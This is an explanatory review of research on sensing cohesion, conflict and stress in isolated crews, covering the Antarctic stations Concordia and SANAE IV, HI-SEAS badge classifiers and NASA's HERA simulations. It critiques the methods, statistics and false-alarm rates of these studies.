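The graph shows a change that a psychologist might want to ask about, but the study has no information on whether this person was unhappy, had quarrelled with someone or had taken up a solitary hobby. The researchers picked the example after the winter, when they could see everyone's complete record. An alarm has to use a rule fixed in advance, and nobody counted how many other people such a rule would have flagged. It might have flagged crew member 5 of the 2016 crew, who departed from the average only in June, when the station takes a week off to celebrate midwinter.

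#### A check that gave opposite answers

To find out whether time together reflected good relations, the researchers asked the European Space Agency's doctor in each crew to rate everyone, including himself or herself, after the winter. The doctor scored each person from 0 to 10 on five statements, which covered appropriate humour, appreciation of others, tidiness with personal items, tidiness with work items, and whether the doctor would want that person on another mission.

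The researchers compared these ratings with time spent near others, time spent alone, and how strongly each person contributed to general mixing. For all three measures, the correlation was positive in one year's crew and negative in the other's.

Most of the correlations were weak. The strongest came from 2015, when the doctor gave lower ratings to people who mixed more with the whole crew. Mixing accounted for 38% of the variation in the ratings (a correlation of about −0.62). With 11 people, a correlation of that size is barely significant on its own, and this was one of six correlations.

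The ratings were a poor test because each crew had only one rater, working from memory, and two of the five statements concerned tidiness. An untidy person can still hold a crew together. The sign change therefore does not prove that time together is a useless measure of cohesion, but it does mean that the study's conclusion, that proximity is a useful stand-in for cohesion, is supported mainly by its plausibility.

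### Chest sensors and rising suspicion

Cantisani and colleagues followed a single winter crew and defined contact much more narrowly. Twelve people wore chest sensors during the day for two weeks in each of months 1, 3, 6 and 9. The sensors registered a contact when two people faced each other within about 1 to 1.5 metres. At the end of each two-week period, the crew answered questionnaires about loneliness, suspicion, cohesion, conflict and their own performance. Two people left for medical reasons after the first period, and two replacements joined.

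In the questionnaires, loneliness and conflict rose, while cohesion and people's ratings of their own performance fell. The main tests used only the nine or ten people who had answered every time, but the changes went in the same directions in a second analysis that included incomplete records.

Suspicion also increased, although the evidence is weaker. One scale measured ideas of reference, the belief that other people are watching or talking about you. Scores can range from 16 to 80, and the average rose from 18.5 in month 3 to 22.4 in month 6. The researchers chose that comparison after looking at the graph, and their reported p-value of 0.03 matches a one-tailed test, which is used to detect change in only one direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.06. However, their second analysis found an upward trend over the whole winter.

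One crew member scored above 40 on both suspicion scales, in the range that clinicians consider severe. Cantisani and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone so suspicious could function in such a close team, so they repeated the month 3 to month 6 comparison without this person and still found an increase. Leaving out an extreme score is a reasonable way to check an average, but the purpose of a monitoring system would be to find people with such scores. A doctor on the station would need to ask what the answers meant before dismissing them.

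The sensors showed that French and Italian crew members spent more of their contact time with people from their own country, a tendency that was strongest in month 9. Shared language is an obvious explanation, and jobs may also have contributed.

The most surprising result from combining the sensor data with the questionnaires was that when people had more contact than was usual for them, they also tended to report more suspicion and conflict, less cohesion and poorer performance. Cantisani and colleagues suggest that people who deal with everyone in a divided crew get caught between the factions. Suspicious people may also need more personal space, which is scarce at Concordia. Or lonely people may seek company and find it unsatisfying, although the link between contact and loneliness was not quite statistically significant. The data cannot show whether the contact or the strain came first.

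#### Did contact rise or fall?

The paper's results and discussion sections contradict each other. The results show that people spent less time in contact each day in month 9 than in month 1, but according to the discussion, interactions "tended to increase across time".

The statistical test in the results shows only that the two months differed. The researchers inferred the direction of the difference from the curves. In the discussion, they may be referring to contact within the national groups, which did increase, but they do not say so.

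Whether contact rose or fell over the winter affects how to interpret the main finding. Conflict and suspicion grew during the winter. If contact also grew, all three could have risen together simply because time was passing. If contact fell, the passage of time would have pushed the correlation towards negative, and the link between contact and conflict would have to be strong enough to overcome that. The researchers have published their anonymised data, so someone else could check which way contact changed.

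### When the sensor comes off

About 40% of the daily records from the chest sensors contained no contact, compared with about 10% of those from the sensors fixed to the walls of rooms. People who share a canteen rarely go a whole day without facing anyone, so Cantisani and colleagues conclude that part of the difference came from people not wearing their sensors.

Some crew members took the sensor off on purpose. The station doctor saw no general refusal to wear it, but noticed that people sometimes removed it during periods when they were also keeping away from others. The missing data may therefore contain information about what the researchers wanted to measure. Cantisani and colleagues recommend studying sensor removal as a possible sign of strain.

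It also distorts the remaining data, and the distortion depends on how researchers treat the gaps:

- If an unworn sensor counts as zero contact, its owner looks completely isolated, even after a long dinner with the crew. Crewmates lose recorded contact as well, because a meeting requires two working sensors. In a crew of 12, one missing sensor removes 11 of the 66 possible pairs.
- If researchers leave those days out, they lose the days when the person was most withdrawn. The average then comes from better days, and the crew looks more sociable than it was.

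Sensor removal could also distort the measured link between contact and conflict. If people took the sensor off when distressed and the gap counted as zero contact, distress would appear to go with less contact. The study found the reverse, so the true link might be stronger than the recorded one. But if people removed their sensors to relax privately with friends, the remaining data would overrepresent work and tense meetings, and contact would look worse for people than it was.

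The wristband study has a related problem because it was meant to identify people who withdrew, but it excluded the four who wore the device least. They may have found it uncomfortable, or they may have been avoiding the crew. Basner and colleagues say they do not know how the exclusions affected the results. An advantage of wristbands is that they record movement, which can help show when nobody is wearing them.

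Participants in the chest-sensor study had the right to stop at any time by taking out the battery. If doing so set off an alarm that prompted a call from a psychologist, people would be less free to use that right, and some would probably leave the sensor running in a drawer.

### Why the studies point in different directions

The studies disagree partly because Basner and colleagues assumed that more time together meant more cohesion, while Cantisani and colleagues asked the crew about cohesion and found that it was lower when contact was higher. Basner and colleagues tried to check their assumption, but the result was inconclusive. The studies' designs also differ in almost every respect.

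| | Basner and colleagues | Cantisani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People and crews | 21 people analysed, two crews | 12 participants, one crew |
| What counts as contact | Wristbands detect each other, usually within 10–20 m indoors | Two people face each other within 1–1.5 m |
| When the sensors ran | Throughout the winter | Two weeks in each of four months |
| Measure for comparison | One doctor's ratings after the winter | Each person's own answers about the previous two weeks |
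| Type of comparison | Between different people | Between different months for the same person |

Sensor range explains some of the conflict. On an open floor, the wristband's 10-metre range covers about 314 square metres, a fifth of Concordia's total floor area, while the chest sensor's 1.5-metre range covers about seven. If someone reads in the corner of the lounge while others play cards, the wristband records them as with the group and the chest sensor records them as alone. A crew could spread out through the building while its remaining close encounters became more frequent and more tense, so both studies could be right about their own crews. Testing this would require one crew to wear both devices, which neither study attempted.

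Work schedules may matter just as much. A cook meets everyone, and two technicians who dislike each other may still have to repair a generator together. The Mars-500 researchers excluded mornings to filter out work contact, but neither Concordia study separated work from leisure. Basner and colleagues avoided analysing jobs because that could have identified individuals. They argue that comparing people with their own past reduces the problem, which is true as long as the work stays the same. If a breakdown brings people together for a stressful week, contact and conflict will both rise even though the contact did not cause the conflict.

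The chest-sensor study has the stronger comparison measure for cohesion. It used answers the whole crew gave at the time, which are better evidence than one doctor's later opinion of each person's manners. Those answers are self-reports, though, and may suffer from underreporting.

Comparing different people rather than the same person over time could by itself reverse the result. Sociable people may be better liked than solitary people, even if each person feels worse in months with more contact. The comparison over time is more relevant to monitoring, because an alarm has to react to change.

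Chance differences between crews may explain more than any of this. There were only three crews, and the two in the wristband study produced conflicting results despite using the same station and survey. Cantisani and colleagues describe their own crew as a sample of one at the group level. They also point to earlier research on three South Pole crews, whose social networks developed quite differently from year to year. Until researchers have data from many more winters, a psychologist can treat a change in contact as a reason to ask the crew member about it, but cannot tell from it whether the crew is doing well or badly.

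### The assault allegation at SANAE IV

People outside another Antarctic base learned of a serious conflict there because team members told them. SANAE IV is a South African station more than 4,000 kilometres from the mainland, where nine people were due to spend about 13 months. Their ship left Cape Town on 1 February 2025. South Africa's environment department said in a statement, *Forestry, Fisheries and the Environment on Sunday Times article related to Antarctica*, that it received a report of an alleged assault between two team members on 27 February.

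The public found out more than two weeks later, when South Africa's Sunday Times described a team member's email asking for help. *Trapped Antarctic scientists beg for help after 'assault and death threats'* (Ahmed, 2025) quotes the writer as fearing they "might become the next victim". The writer accused a colleague of physically assaulting one person, threatening to kill that person and sexually assaulting someone else. The department said that reports of sexual assault were incorrect but that it was investigating an allegation of sexual harassment.

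The BBC's *Scientists at Antarctic base rocked by alleged assault* reports that a government spokesperson confirmed "there was an assault" and said it followed a dispute over a weather-dependent task that required a schedule change. The environment minister, Dion George, said the man had argued with and then attacked the team leader.

News outlets disagree about when the team member sent the email. ABC News' *Fear at isolated Antarctica base as man accused of attacking colleague, threats* dates it to February, around the time of the first report, while Ahmed dates it to the week before the story appeared. If the later date is right, at least one person still felt unsafe about two weeks into the department's intervention.

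The department used counsellors and other professionals to mediate remotely, and said they were in contact with the base almost daily. The accused man underwent another psychological evaluation, wrote an apology to the victim and agreed to apologise to the whole team. The department also opened a disciplinary process under its labour rules. It did not remove anyone, saying no incident had required it to. The next supply ship was not due until December, although people in the Antarctic research community told the BBC that South Africa had access to a suitable ship and aircraft if it needed them.

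Someone may have missed an earlier warning, but this is disputed. The Sunday Independent's *SA not removing Antarctic base member accused of assault* (2025) reports a claim that people had raised concerns about the man while he could still have gone home on the ship. The department replied that "all was in order" when the ship left for Antarctica on 1 February. That does not answer the claim, because problems could have emerged after the team arrived at the base and before the ship left for home.

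Every member of the team had passed background, medical and psychological checks before the mission, but this screening did not prevent the conflict. Proximity sensors probably would not have identified it either. They would have recorded the team leader and the man close together, as they would during a friendly conversation. They might have shown people avoiding him afterwards, but by then the department already had a report. The department's harder problem was protecting eight people from 4,000 kilometres away.

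Modise (2025) reported in *SA-Antarctica saga* on 25 March that the investigation was still under way. The South African National Antarctic Programme (SANAP) says a relief team sailed from Cape Town on 24 December 2025 and took over the base. No outcome of the investigation appears to have become public.

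## HI-SEAS: machine learning on data from worn badges

Researchers at Concordia measured contact and compared it with what people said about the crew. At HI-SEAS, the Hawaii Space Exploration Analog and Simulation, another group trained programs on data from sociometric badges to try to predict how crew members would rate their mood, cohesion and individual conversations. The two resulting papers, from 2018 and 2022, are early work based on the same crew.

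### A dome on a volcano

The habitat is a dome about 2,500 metres up Mauna Loa, on bare rock that resembles Martian basalt. *Biobehavioral and psychosocial stress changes during three 8–12 month spaceflight analog missions* (Dunn Rosenberg, Jannasch and colleagues, 2022) describes about 120 square metres of living space for six people, with private rooms smaller than five square metres and thin walls without soundproofing. A server delays every message by 20 minutes each way. Crews eat food that keeps without refrigeration, shower for six to eight minutes a week and go outside only in mock spacesuits. Staff drop off supplies quietly at odd hours to avoid meeting the crew. Unlike an Antarctic crew, a HI-SEAS crew could leave within about 30 minutes in an emergency.

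The badge data come from the second mission and cover 31 March to 24 July 2014. Four women and two men aged 26 to 60 began the mission, and one left early for personal reasons, so both classifiers use data from five people. They wore the badges around their necks while awake, except during activities such as exercise and showering. Each badge recorded movement and the loudness of sound, but not words. Its infrared sensor detected another badge when the two wearers faced each other at close range, and its Bluetooth radio detected nearby badges.

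Psychologists and engineers at Michigan State University collected the data. HI-SEAS's *Team Processes and Team Effectiveness* describes their plan to measure how much cohesion, collaboration and conflict normally vary, and then build a system that responds when a crew leaves that range. The response could go to one crew member, a pair, the crew's leader or people on the ground.

The badges were imperfect instruments. Chaffin, Heidl and colleagues (2015), in *The Promise and Perils of Wearable Sensors in Organizational Research*, tested badges from the same manufacturer. The infrared sensor detected a facing badge about 16 times a minute at one metre, rarely at two metres and never beyond that, so it would miss two people talking across a room. When 24 badges recorded the same sounds, differences between the badges accounted for 23% of the variation in volume. In scripted conversations, the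 speaking times measured with the manufacturer's recommended settings had a correlation of only 0.15 with the real ones, and the best settings reached only 0.36.

A badge with a sensitive microphone makes its wearer always seem louder than everyone else. This does little harm if researchers compare one person's days with each other and that person keeps the same badge, but it matters more if they use a trained model on a new crew with new badges.

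### TeamSense: good days and less good days

In *TeamSense* (2018), Zhang, Olenick and colleagues used the crew's own ratings as ground truth. Twice a day, crew members rated how tense, energetic and happy they felt on nine-point scales. They also rated task cohesion (the team felt committed to its work) and social cohesion (it was maintaining its relationships) from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues averaged each person's ratings for each day, which gave 451 person-days of data.

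From the badges they calculated 23 features for each person and day:

- Seven features counted face-to-face contact, in total and with each crewmate.
- Eight described the person's own movement and voice.
- Eight measured mimicry during face-to-face contact. "Mirroring" was high when two people became more or less animated at the same time. "Influence" was meant to show whether one person's changes led the other to follow.

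#### Individual mood

The program's task was to separate days with a mood score below 5 from all other days. Zhang and colleagues trained it on a random 70% of each person's days, tested it on the other 30% and repeated this 50 times. They left out one person who almost never reported a negative mood, so the results cover four people.

The AUCs ranged from 0.52 to 0.58, barely better than guessing. The program was right about tension on 84% of days, but always predicting the more common answer would have been right on 83%. The largest gain was for energy, at 76% against 71%. TeamSense was therefore close to useless for finding an unhappy crew member, which is probably the task a flight surgeon would care about most.

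#### Group cohesion

For their better-known result, which concerns the crew as a whole, Zhang and colleagues took 17 features for each person and calculated the crew's minimum, maximum, mean, median and spread of each feature, giving 85 numbers per day. They kept 95 days on which at least four people had supplied data. They labelled a day "low" if the crew's average cohesion rating was below its mission-wide mean and "high" if it was above.

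They then used logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. They tested the program by training it on all the days but one, predicting the day left out, and repeating this for every day.

For task cohesion the AUC was 0.80. It rose to 0.84 when the researchers removed the 20% of days with scores closest to the average, but a working system could not do this because it would need the questionnaire answers to identify those days. Accuracy on the full data was 74.7%, compared with 59.5% for always guessing the more common label. These percentages fit a test on 79 days, not 95. If so, the program was right on 59 days, 12 more than the simple guess. Social cohesion was harder to predict, with an accuracy of 64% compared with 52% for the simple guess.

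Badge data predicted task cohesion better than the crew's own mood ratings, which reached an AUC of 0.71. This is promising for passive monitoring, but there are several reasons for caution.

"Low" meant low for this crew, whose average cohesion was high. The program learned to separate the crew's better days from its slightly worse ones, and nobody knows how well it would work on a crew whose cohesion was collapsing. The test was also easier than real use. When Zhang and colleagues left out a Tuesday, for example, the program had already trained on the Monday and the Wednesday, which were probably similar. Training on the first two months and predicting the last two would have been a more realistic test. They also did not compare the program with a prediction based on the date alone. With about as many input numbers as days, a program can easily pick up coincidences, although their version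 of logistic regression limits this by shrinking weak weights.

The most important feature for both kinds of cohesion was the total contact of the crew member who had the least. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this person may have lost motivation or opportunities to engage with the others, and that a low value could serve as an alarm. But they ranked features by the size of their weights, ignoring whether they were positive or negative, so the ranking does not show that less contact went with lower cohesion. Elsewhere in the paper, people who had more face-to-face contact on a given day tended to rate cohesion slightly lower, and Cantisani and colleagues later found a similar pattern at Concordia. An alarm triggered by low contact could therefore go off when cohesion is not low.

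### Judging a single conversation

Because a daily average can hide one bad argument, Gedik, Olenick and colleagues (2022), in *Capturing Interaction Quality in Long Duration (Simulated) Space Missions with Wearables*, tried to judge individual interactions in the same crew. In the twice-daily survey, people had named the crewmates in their most recent interaction and rated from 1 to 6 how effective it was, how satisfied they felt and how frustrated. The researchers grouped the ratings into low, medium and high. After they discarded faulty entries and those without sensor data, 327 interactions remained.

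#### Finding the conversation

The survey did not record when the interaction took place, so Gedik and colleagues searched the infrared and Bluetooth data from the same day for periods when it was likely to have happened. They scored each period by averaging three values between 0 and 1, which measured how well the people detected matched the people named, how recent the period was and how long it lasted.

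The formula can favour the wrong conversation. The recency score falls by only 0.125 for a conversation that ended three hours earlier, while the match score falls by 0.143 if the sensors miss one of four named crewmates. A lunch with all four that ended three hours ago therefore scores higher than a conversation that has just ended but in which one badge failed to register, even if the person was rating the more recent conversation. Length has little effect because the researchers divided it by a full day, so half an hour adds just 0.02. They could not check how often the method chose correctly, since nobody had recorded the true times.

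#### From sound and movement to a rating

Gedik and colleagues used neural networks, programs that learn their own features from data instead of relying on features that a researcher designs. The process had three steps:

1. Temporal convolutional networks, which look for patterns over time, turned each person's movement and sound into short lists of numbers. The person who gave the rating had separate networks from the others, because two people can experience the same conversation differently.
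2. A "pooling" layer combined these lists into one description of fixed size, however many people took part. It did this by learning a few reference points and adding up how far each person's numbers lay from them.
3. Three final branches predicted effectiveness, satisfaction and frustration. The researchers trained them together, since the three ratings were related.

The pooling step also handled missing data. Only about 34% of the interactions had sensor data from everyone named in the survey, and discarding the rest would have left about 110 examples. Pooling could use data from whichever badges were running, though performance still tended to fall as more people's data were missing.

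The researchers divided the interactions into five parts and ran five rounds, each using three parts for training, one for adjusting the program and one for testing. The mean AUC was 0.64, so the program put two interactions with different ratings in the right order a little less than two times out of three. Frustration was the hardest rating to predict with this method and every alternative they tried. This is a drawback for a monitoring system, because a frustrating conversation is more likely to need attention than a satisfying one.

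Features like those in TeamSense did worst of all on single interactions, and no better than chance for frustration. Gedik and colleagues point out that averages designed to describe a whole day may carry little information about a few minutes. The scores of 0.80 and 0.64 don't show that TeamSense is the better program, because the two programs predicted different things.

### Would the programs work on another crew?

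Neither paper shows whether its models would work for people outside the crew, because both used the same crew's data for training and testing. Gedik and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not guarantee results for new people, and suggest gradually adding a newcomer's data to the training set at the start of a mission.

Some of what a program learns from one crew cannot transfer to another because it concerns particular people. In TeamSense, more contact with crew members 1, 2 and 3 went with better mood, while more contact with crew member 6 went with worse mood. The cohesion program did not use contact with specific individuals, so it might transfer more easily, but a convincing test would require training it on several crews and trying it on a crew excluded from the training.

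A classifier can perform worse on people whose data it was not trained on. In *Consumer-Grade Wearable Sensors for Classifying Pilot Workload and Stress During Real Flight*, Xu, Cao and colleagues (2026) recorded heart activity, skin conductance and skin temperature in 35 pilots flying a small aircraft. They used the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. For stress, the score was 0.853 when the classifier had trained on data from the same pilot and 0.607 when it had not.

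The difference overstates how much personal data can help. Xu and colleagues cut the recordings into overlapping 30-second windows, so parts of the same manoeuvre could appear in both training and test data. When they instead held out a whole manoeuvre from the same pilot, the results were unstable. The 0.607 is the safer figure, and it comes from a sample seven times as large as the HI-SEAS crew.

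The mission's length is another problem. Michigan State University's *MSU research is helping future workers in space prepare for missions* reports that, in the group's later research on year-long isolation, social cohesion broke down four to seven months into missions. The second HI-SEAS mission lasted less than four months, so if that timing is right, the programs were trained on data from a crew that went home before cohesion usually breaks down. The university also describes its later badge as more accurate than self-report. TeamSense cannot support that claim, because it counted a prediction as correct only when it agreed with self-report.

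#### What has followed

More recent studies cover a wider range of people and places but have not settled the question. Basner and colleagues and Cantisani's group measured proximity, but not sound, at Concordia. *We have liftoff* (Le Roy, Claverie and colleagues, 2025) pooled data from 84 people in four settings: a nuclear submarine, parabolic flights, a sea survival exercise and a simulated chemical or similar attack. The team's program used measurements taken beforehand to predict, with 79% accuracy, which of three "adaptation profiles" a person would show.

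This sample was larger, but only the 19 submariners spent weeks in isolation. The other exercises lasted between a few hours and five days. The profiles described changes in heart rhythm and body awareness, not whether anyone became distressed or performed poorly. The program is also meant to prepare people before a mission and does not monitor them during one.

Results outside spaceflight research are uneven too. *Digital phenotyping for assessment and prediction of interoception, chronic stress, and self-regulation*, a 2026 scoping review, found 11 studies of stress, five of which used machine learning. One reached 79% accuracy, and another had an F1 score of only 0.43. Dickerson and colleagues' 2026 review of astronaut performance still describes behavioural monitoring as poorly integrated with decisions during a mission.

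### Stress in three longer missions

Dunn Rosenberg and colleagues studied more people over a longer time than the badge papers did. They followed 18 people in three crews of six between 2014 and 2017, on missions of eight, twelve and eight months, to learn when stress rose and fell and whether the pattern matched older theories about isolation.

They measured stress in several ways:

- Hair samples, taken monthly, contained hormones including cortisol, which the body releases under stress.
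- Urine samples contained stress hormones, the signalling chemicals dopamine and serotonin, a by-product of the sleep hormone melatonin, and markers of chemical damage to cells.
- Wristbands recorded sleep, activity and, in one crew, resting heart rate.
- Questionnaires covered general health and perceived stress, and crews also recorded how often they joined in group activities.

All 18 people gave hair samples and answered questionnaires, but only 12 gave urine samples, 10 had usable wristband data and 4 had resting heart rate data. The wristbands failed during the 12-month mission and were replaced with a different model, so activity and heart rate data from the last three months are not directly comparable with those from the first nine.

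#### Sorting days into stressed and not stressed

To combine such different data, the researchers rescaled each person's series of measurements:

Scaled value = (standard deviation ÷ mean) × (value − 0.95 × minimum) ÷ (maximum − 0.95 × minimum)

The first part shrinks series that hardly vary, so that a trivial change does not look like a large one. The second part puts values on a scale from almost 0 to 1. The researchers then used k-means clustering to sort each person's data into two or three groups of similar values, such as high and low cortisol. They decided from existing knowledge which group meant stress, for example high cortisol or short sleep. Finally, they calculated the percentage of available indicators in the "stressed" group at each point in the mission.

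The method has two weaknesses. First, clustering always produces a high group and a low group, even for someone who was calm throughout, so the percentages can show when a crew was more stressed than usual but not whether the stress was serious. Second, the rescaling does less than intended, because multiplying a whole series by the same number does not change which values lie close together and so should not change the groups. Once the values are converted to 1s and 0s, a series that barely changed counts as much as one that varied widely.

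There was no independent record of bad days to check the labels against. The researchers mention encouraging evidence for the rescaling, but it comes from only one participant, whose cortisol peaked in April, the month that person also rated as the most stressful.

#### The middle of the mission

The bodily and behavioural indicators were highest in the first month and again around the halfway point. The psychological and social indicators built up over time, dropped sharply just before halfway and rose sharply after it. In the first two of the three missions, perceived stress rose between months five and seven and stayed high until the end. Dunn Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that help with stress matters most around the halfway point, or at four to six months.

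Both crews with wristbands became less active at around six months, which was halfway through the twelve-month mission but three-quarters of the way through the eight-month one. This timing fits elapsed time better than a fixed stage of the mission. With only two crews it is just a hint, though it agrees with the late low point in Mars-500. The third-quarter phenomenon also predicts a recovery towards the end, which neither crew showed.

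The biological samples would be too slow for an alarm. Urine stayed in the habitat's freezer until a resupply visit and then went to a laboratory on the mainland, and hair reflects hormone levels from about two weeks earlier. Dunn Rosenberg and colleagues recommend simpler daily signals, such as resting heart rate on waking and changes in bedtime, which may show that people are avoiding each other. They also prefer sliding scales to long questionnaires, which people start to answer out of habit.

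### How many alarms would be false?

Suppose a detector with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity checks six people every day for 520 days, the length of Mars-500. That makes 3,120 person-days. Assume that 2% of them, about 62, are days of serious distress.

It would correctly flag about 50 of the 62 days of serious distress (80%) and wrongly flag about 612 of the other 3,058 days (20%). Only about 50 of the 662 alarms, or 7.5%, would be right. Mission control would receive more than one alarm a day, and about 12 days of serious distress would still be missed.

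This hypothetical detector is more accurate than the real programs. If the scores for good and bad days follow bell curves of equal width, 80% sensitivity and specificity correspond to an AUC of about 0.88. An AUC of 0.64 corresponds to only about 60% for each, in which case 3% of alarms would be correct. The share of correct alarms depends just as much on how common bad days are. If 10% of days were bad, 31% of the 80% detector's alarms would be correct.

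Two changes could improve the results without a new sensor. The first is to compare people with their own normal state, or personal baseline, because the same rise in heart rate can reflect different levels of stress in different people (*Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Wearable Sensors for Advanced Health Monitoring and Diagnosis*, 2026). The second is to wait for repeated signals. The table assumes that a personal baseline raises specificity to 90%, that periods of distress last for many days and that the detector's errors on different days are independent.

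| Rule for an alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right | Average days of distress until the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flagged day | 50 | 612 | 7.5% | 1.3 |
| One flagged day, personal baseline | 50 | 306 | 14% | 1.3 |
| Two flagged days in a row | 40 | 122 | 25% | 2.8 |
| Three flagged days in a row | 32 | 24 | 57% | 4.8 |
| Two in a row, personal baseline | 40 | 31 | 57% | 2.8 |

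Waiting for three flagged days removes 96% of the false alarms, but on average a person would be in serious distress for almost five days before anyone noticed. A crisis that lasted two days would never set off the alarm. That may be acceptable for slow withdrawal from the crew, but not for delirium or a risk of suicide.

The gains would probably be smaller in practice because the same errors recur. A person with a cold may sound subdued all week, and someone who keeps to themselves may look withdrawn every day. If the same people triggered false alarms day after day, waiting for a third flag would remove few of those alarms. Comparing each person with their own baseline helps with the solitary person, but not with the person who has a cold.

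If the baseline takes 30 days to record, the detector cannot be used in the first month, when the bodily stress indicators at HI-SEAS were among their highest. Recording the baseline before the mission avoids this gap, but data from home are a poor guide to what is normal in a dome. Learning what a particular person's distress looks like takes far longer. If 2% of days are bad, each crew member has about ten bad days in the whole mission, so collecting five examples would take around 250 days.

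## HERA and CHAPEA: NASA's ground simulations

NASA's Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA), a habitat in Houston, takes one four-person crew after another through the same schedule, so researchers can train a program on one crew and test it on another. The researchers who trained programs on badge data at HI-SEAS could not do this because they had only one crew. HERA researchers also decide in advance when each crew will lose sleep, privacy or easy contact with the ground, so they know when a problem should appear and can check whether a test detects it.

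### The same mission, repeated

HERA is a two-storey cylinder of 148.6 cubic metres, just over a quarter the volume of Mars-500. *Cognitive Performance During Confinement and Sleep Restriction* (Nasrini, Hermosillo and colleagues, 2020) describes crews who worked to a timetable like the space station's, practised emergencies and spoke to their families once a week. Mission control could see and hear them around the clock, except when it simulated a communication delay. NASA chooses volunteers who resemble astronauts in age, education and technical skill.

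A campaign normally consists of four missions with the same scenario. The Campaign 4 crews followed identical timelines, according to *Impact of diet on human nutrition, immune response, gut microbiome, and cognition*, a study of those missions. Hurricane Harvey ended the second mission on day 23, so NASA added a fifth.

*Social support from different sources and its relationship with stress* (Bell, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) describes the main stressor in each of the later campaigns. It also covers SIRIUS, a series of Russian-American missions in the same Moscow chambers as Mars-500.

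| Campaign | Crews | Length | Main stressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HERA 1 (2014) | Four crews of four | 7 days | Bedtime at about 3 a.m. on one night |
| HERA 2 (2015) | Four crews of four | 14 days | One full night without sleep |
| HERA 4 (2017–18) | Five crews of four | 45 days | Five hours of sleep on weeknights |
| HERA 5 (2019–20) | Four crews of four | 45 days | Less privacy for sleeping and using the toilet |
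| HERA 6 (2021–23) | Four crews of four | 45 days | More independence from mission control |
| SIRIUS-19 (2019) | One crew of six | 120 days | Five-minute message delay, sleep deprivation |
| SIRIUS-21 (2021–22) | One crew of six, later five | 240 days | Five-minute message delay, three 36-hour periods awake |

HERA also ran four 30-day missions, whose crews took part in *Bidirectional Predictors Between Neurobehavioural Measures During Total Sleep Deprivation*.

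Since the crews in a campaign share a timetable, differences between them are more likely to come from the people. The effect of the stressor is harder to isolate because every crew goes through it. Researchers can compare the same people before, during and after one sleepless night, but they can't do that with a loss of privacy that lasts the whole mission.

### A night without sleep

Nasrini and colleagues studied 32 people in eight crews during the first two campaigns to find out how confinement and lost sleep affect thinking. Every day, each person took Cognition, a set of ten short tests of abilities such as attention, memory, reasoning and recognising emotions in faces. The set includes the Psychomotor Vigilance Test. Participants also rated their tiredness and, in the second campaign, their mood.

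In Campaign 1, crews took the tests at about 2:30 a.m., just before their late bedtime, and only emotion recognition got significantly worse. In Campaign 2, crews stayed awake for about 40 hours. They became slower and less accurate on the Psychomotor Vigilance Test, and slower on a symbol-to-digit matching test and a test of basic hand speed.

The vigilance test result is the most secure. After correction for multiple testing, the p-values were below 0.0001 for speed and below 0.001 for accuracy. A p-value indicates how easily chance could produce a result, but it doesn't measure how badly people performed. Nasrini and colleagues plot the raw scores but give no effect sizes for lost sleep in the text. They do give effect sizes for gradual changes during the missions, and these were small. For example, accuracy on the vigilance test rose by 0.018 standard deviations per session, or about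 a quarter of a standard deviation over 14 daily tests.

The study compared group averages and did not test whether a single score could identify a crew member who had slept badly, so it also gives no sensitivity or specificity.

Practice also makes these tests harder to use as an alarm. Crew members got faster on nine of the ten tests as the missions went on, which could hide a real decline. Researchers can subtract the expected improvement if they know how large it is, but most of their reference data came from tests taken on laptops, while the HERA crews used tablets.

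If the finding on emotions held up, it would matter for conflict, since tired people who misread a crewmate's face might take offence for no reason. But it did not recur in the harsher second campaign. It was also absent in an earlier study of 44 people who missed a night's sleep, although they took the test in the late morning, when the body clock promotes alertness.

During sleep loss, people reported more tiredness, mental fatigue and workload, but no significant increase in unhappiness, stress, depression or conflict. The paper's abstract describes this more broadly as worsened mood. A questionnaire limited to mood would have missed a loss of alertness that a short reaction test detected.

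### What crewmates say about each other

NASA now collects a standard set of measures in HERA, in SIRIUS and on the space station. *Human Factors and Behavioral Performance Exploration Measures in Human Exploration Research Analog* (Bell, Dev and colleagues, 2023) lists sleep, heart rate, personality, social desirability, depression, mood, the Cognition tests and a robotics task. The team measures include cohesion, social support, psychological safety (whether people feel able to speak up) and performance ratings from both the crew and mission control. Researchers can pool data from crews who answered the same questions, which few earlier studies could do.

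The Group Living Skills Survey, one of the newer measures, assesses whether people are good to live with. NASA's analysis of the astronaut's job ranked this skill 13th in importance for six months on the space station but third for a three-year mission like one to Mars. The doctors at Concordia used five of the survey's six items, covering tidiness, humour, appreciation of others and willingness to share another mission. They left out the item on whether people consider their crewmates' preferences. The item on sharing another mission does not count towards the group living score.

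*When people start getting real* (Landon, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested the survey on 83 people in 24 crews, ten of them on the space station. People in HERA and SIRIUS rated themselves and each crewmate, but astronauts rated only the crew as a whole, partly because they traditionally do not evaluate one another.

#### How far the raters agreed

Landon and colleagues report two measures of agreement. Differences between crews accounted for 32% of the variation in ratings of the whole crew. The rest was within crews, because crewmates disagreed or their opinions changed during the mission. The reliability of a crew's average rating was 0.90.

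The second figure is much higher because averaging many ratings cancels out individual differences. The standard formula is:

Reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the first figure and k is the number of ratings in the average. The study had 464 ratings from 24 crews, or about 19 per crew, and with r = 0.32 the formula gives 0.90. The published reliability therefore describes an average over a whole mission. For a single survey of four people, the formula gives about 0.65. An alarm has to work during the mission, so it would have to rely on these less reliable ratings.

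Crewmates agreed even less about how well their team was performing. Differences between crews accounted for only 0.11 of the variation in these ratings, so one round of answers from four people has a reliability of 0.33. Ratings of a particular crewmate as someone to live with were more consistent, at 0.55.

Crews with better group living scores also reported more cohesion. The scores accounted for an extra 28% of the variation in cohesion but only 8% in team performance. The same people gave all these ratings at about the same time, so a cheerful or gloomy outlook could have inflated the correlations.

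#### Friction that crews do not call conflict

The survey may be most useful for finding tension that people are reluctant to call conflict. One crew reported no conflicts, but its survey scores and written comments suggested friction. This finding comes from a preliminary reading of the comments, and one crew is too few to tell how often this happens.

In HERA's second campaign, crew members reported a conflict in about one questionnaire in ten. The daily questionnaire asked about the past week, so crew members could report the same argument more than once and inflate the count, as in Mars-500.

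Landon and colleagues note that simulation crews clash over both work and social matters. The two are hard to separate in a small habitat. Someone who leaves tools out, for example, slows down the next person's work and makes the shared living space unpleasant.

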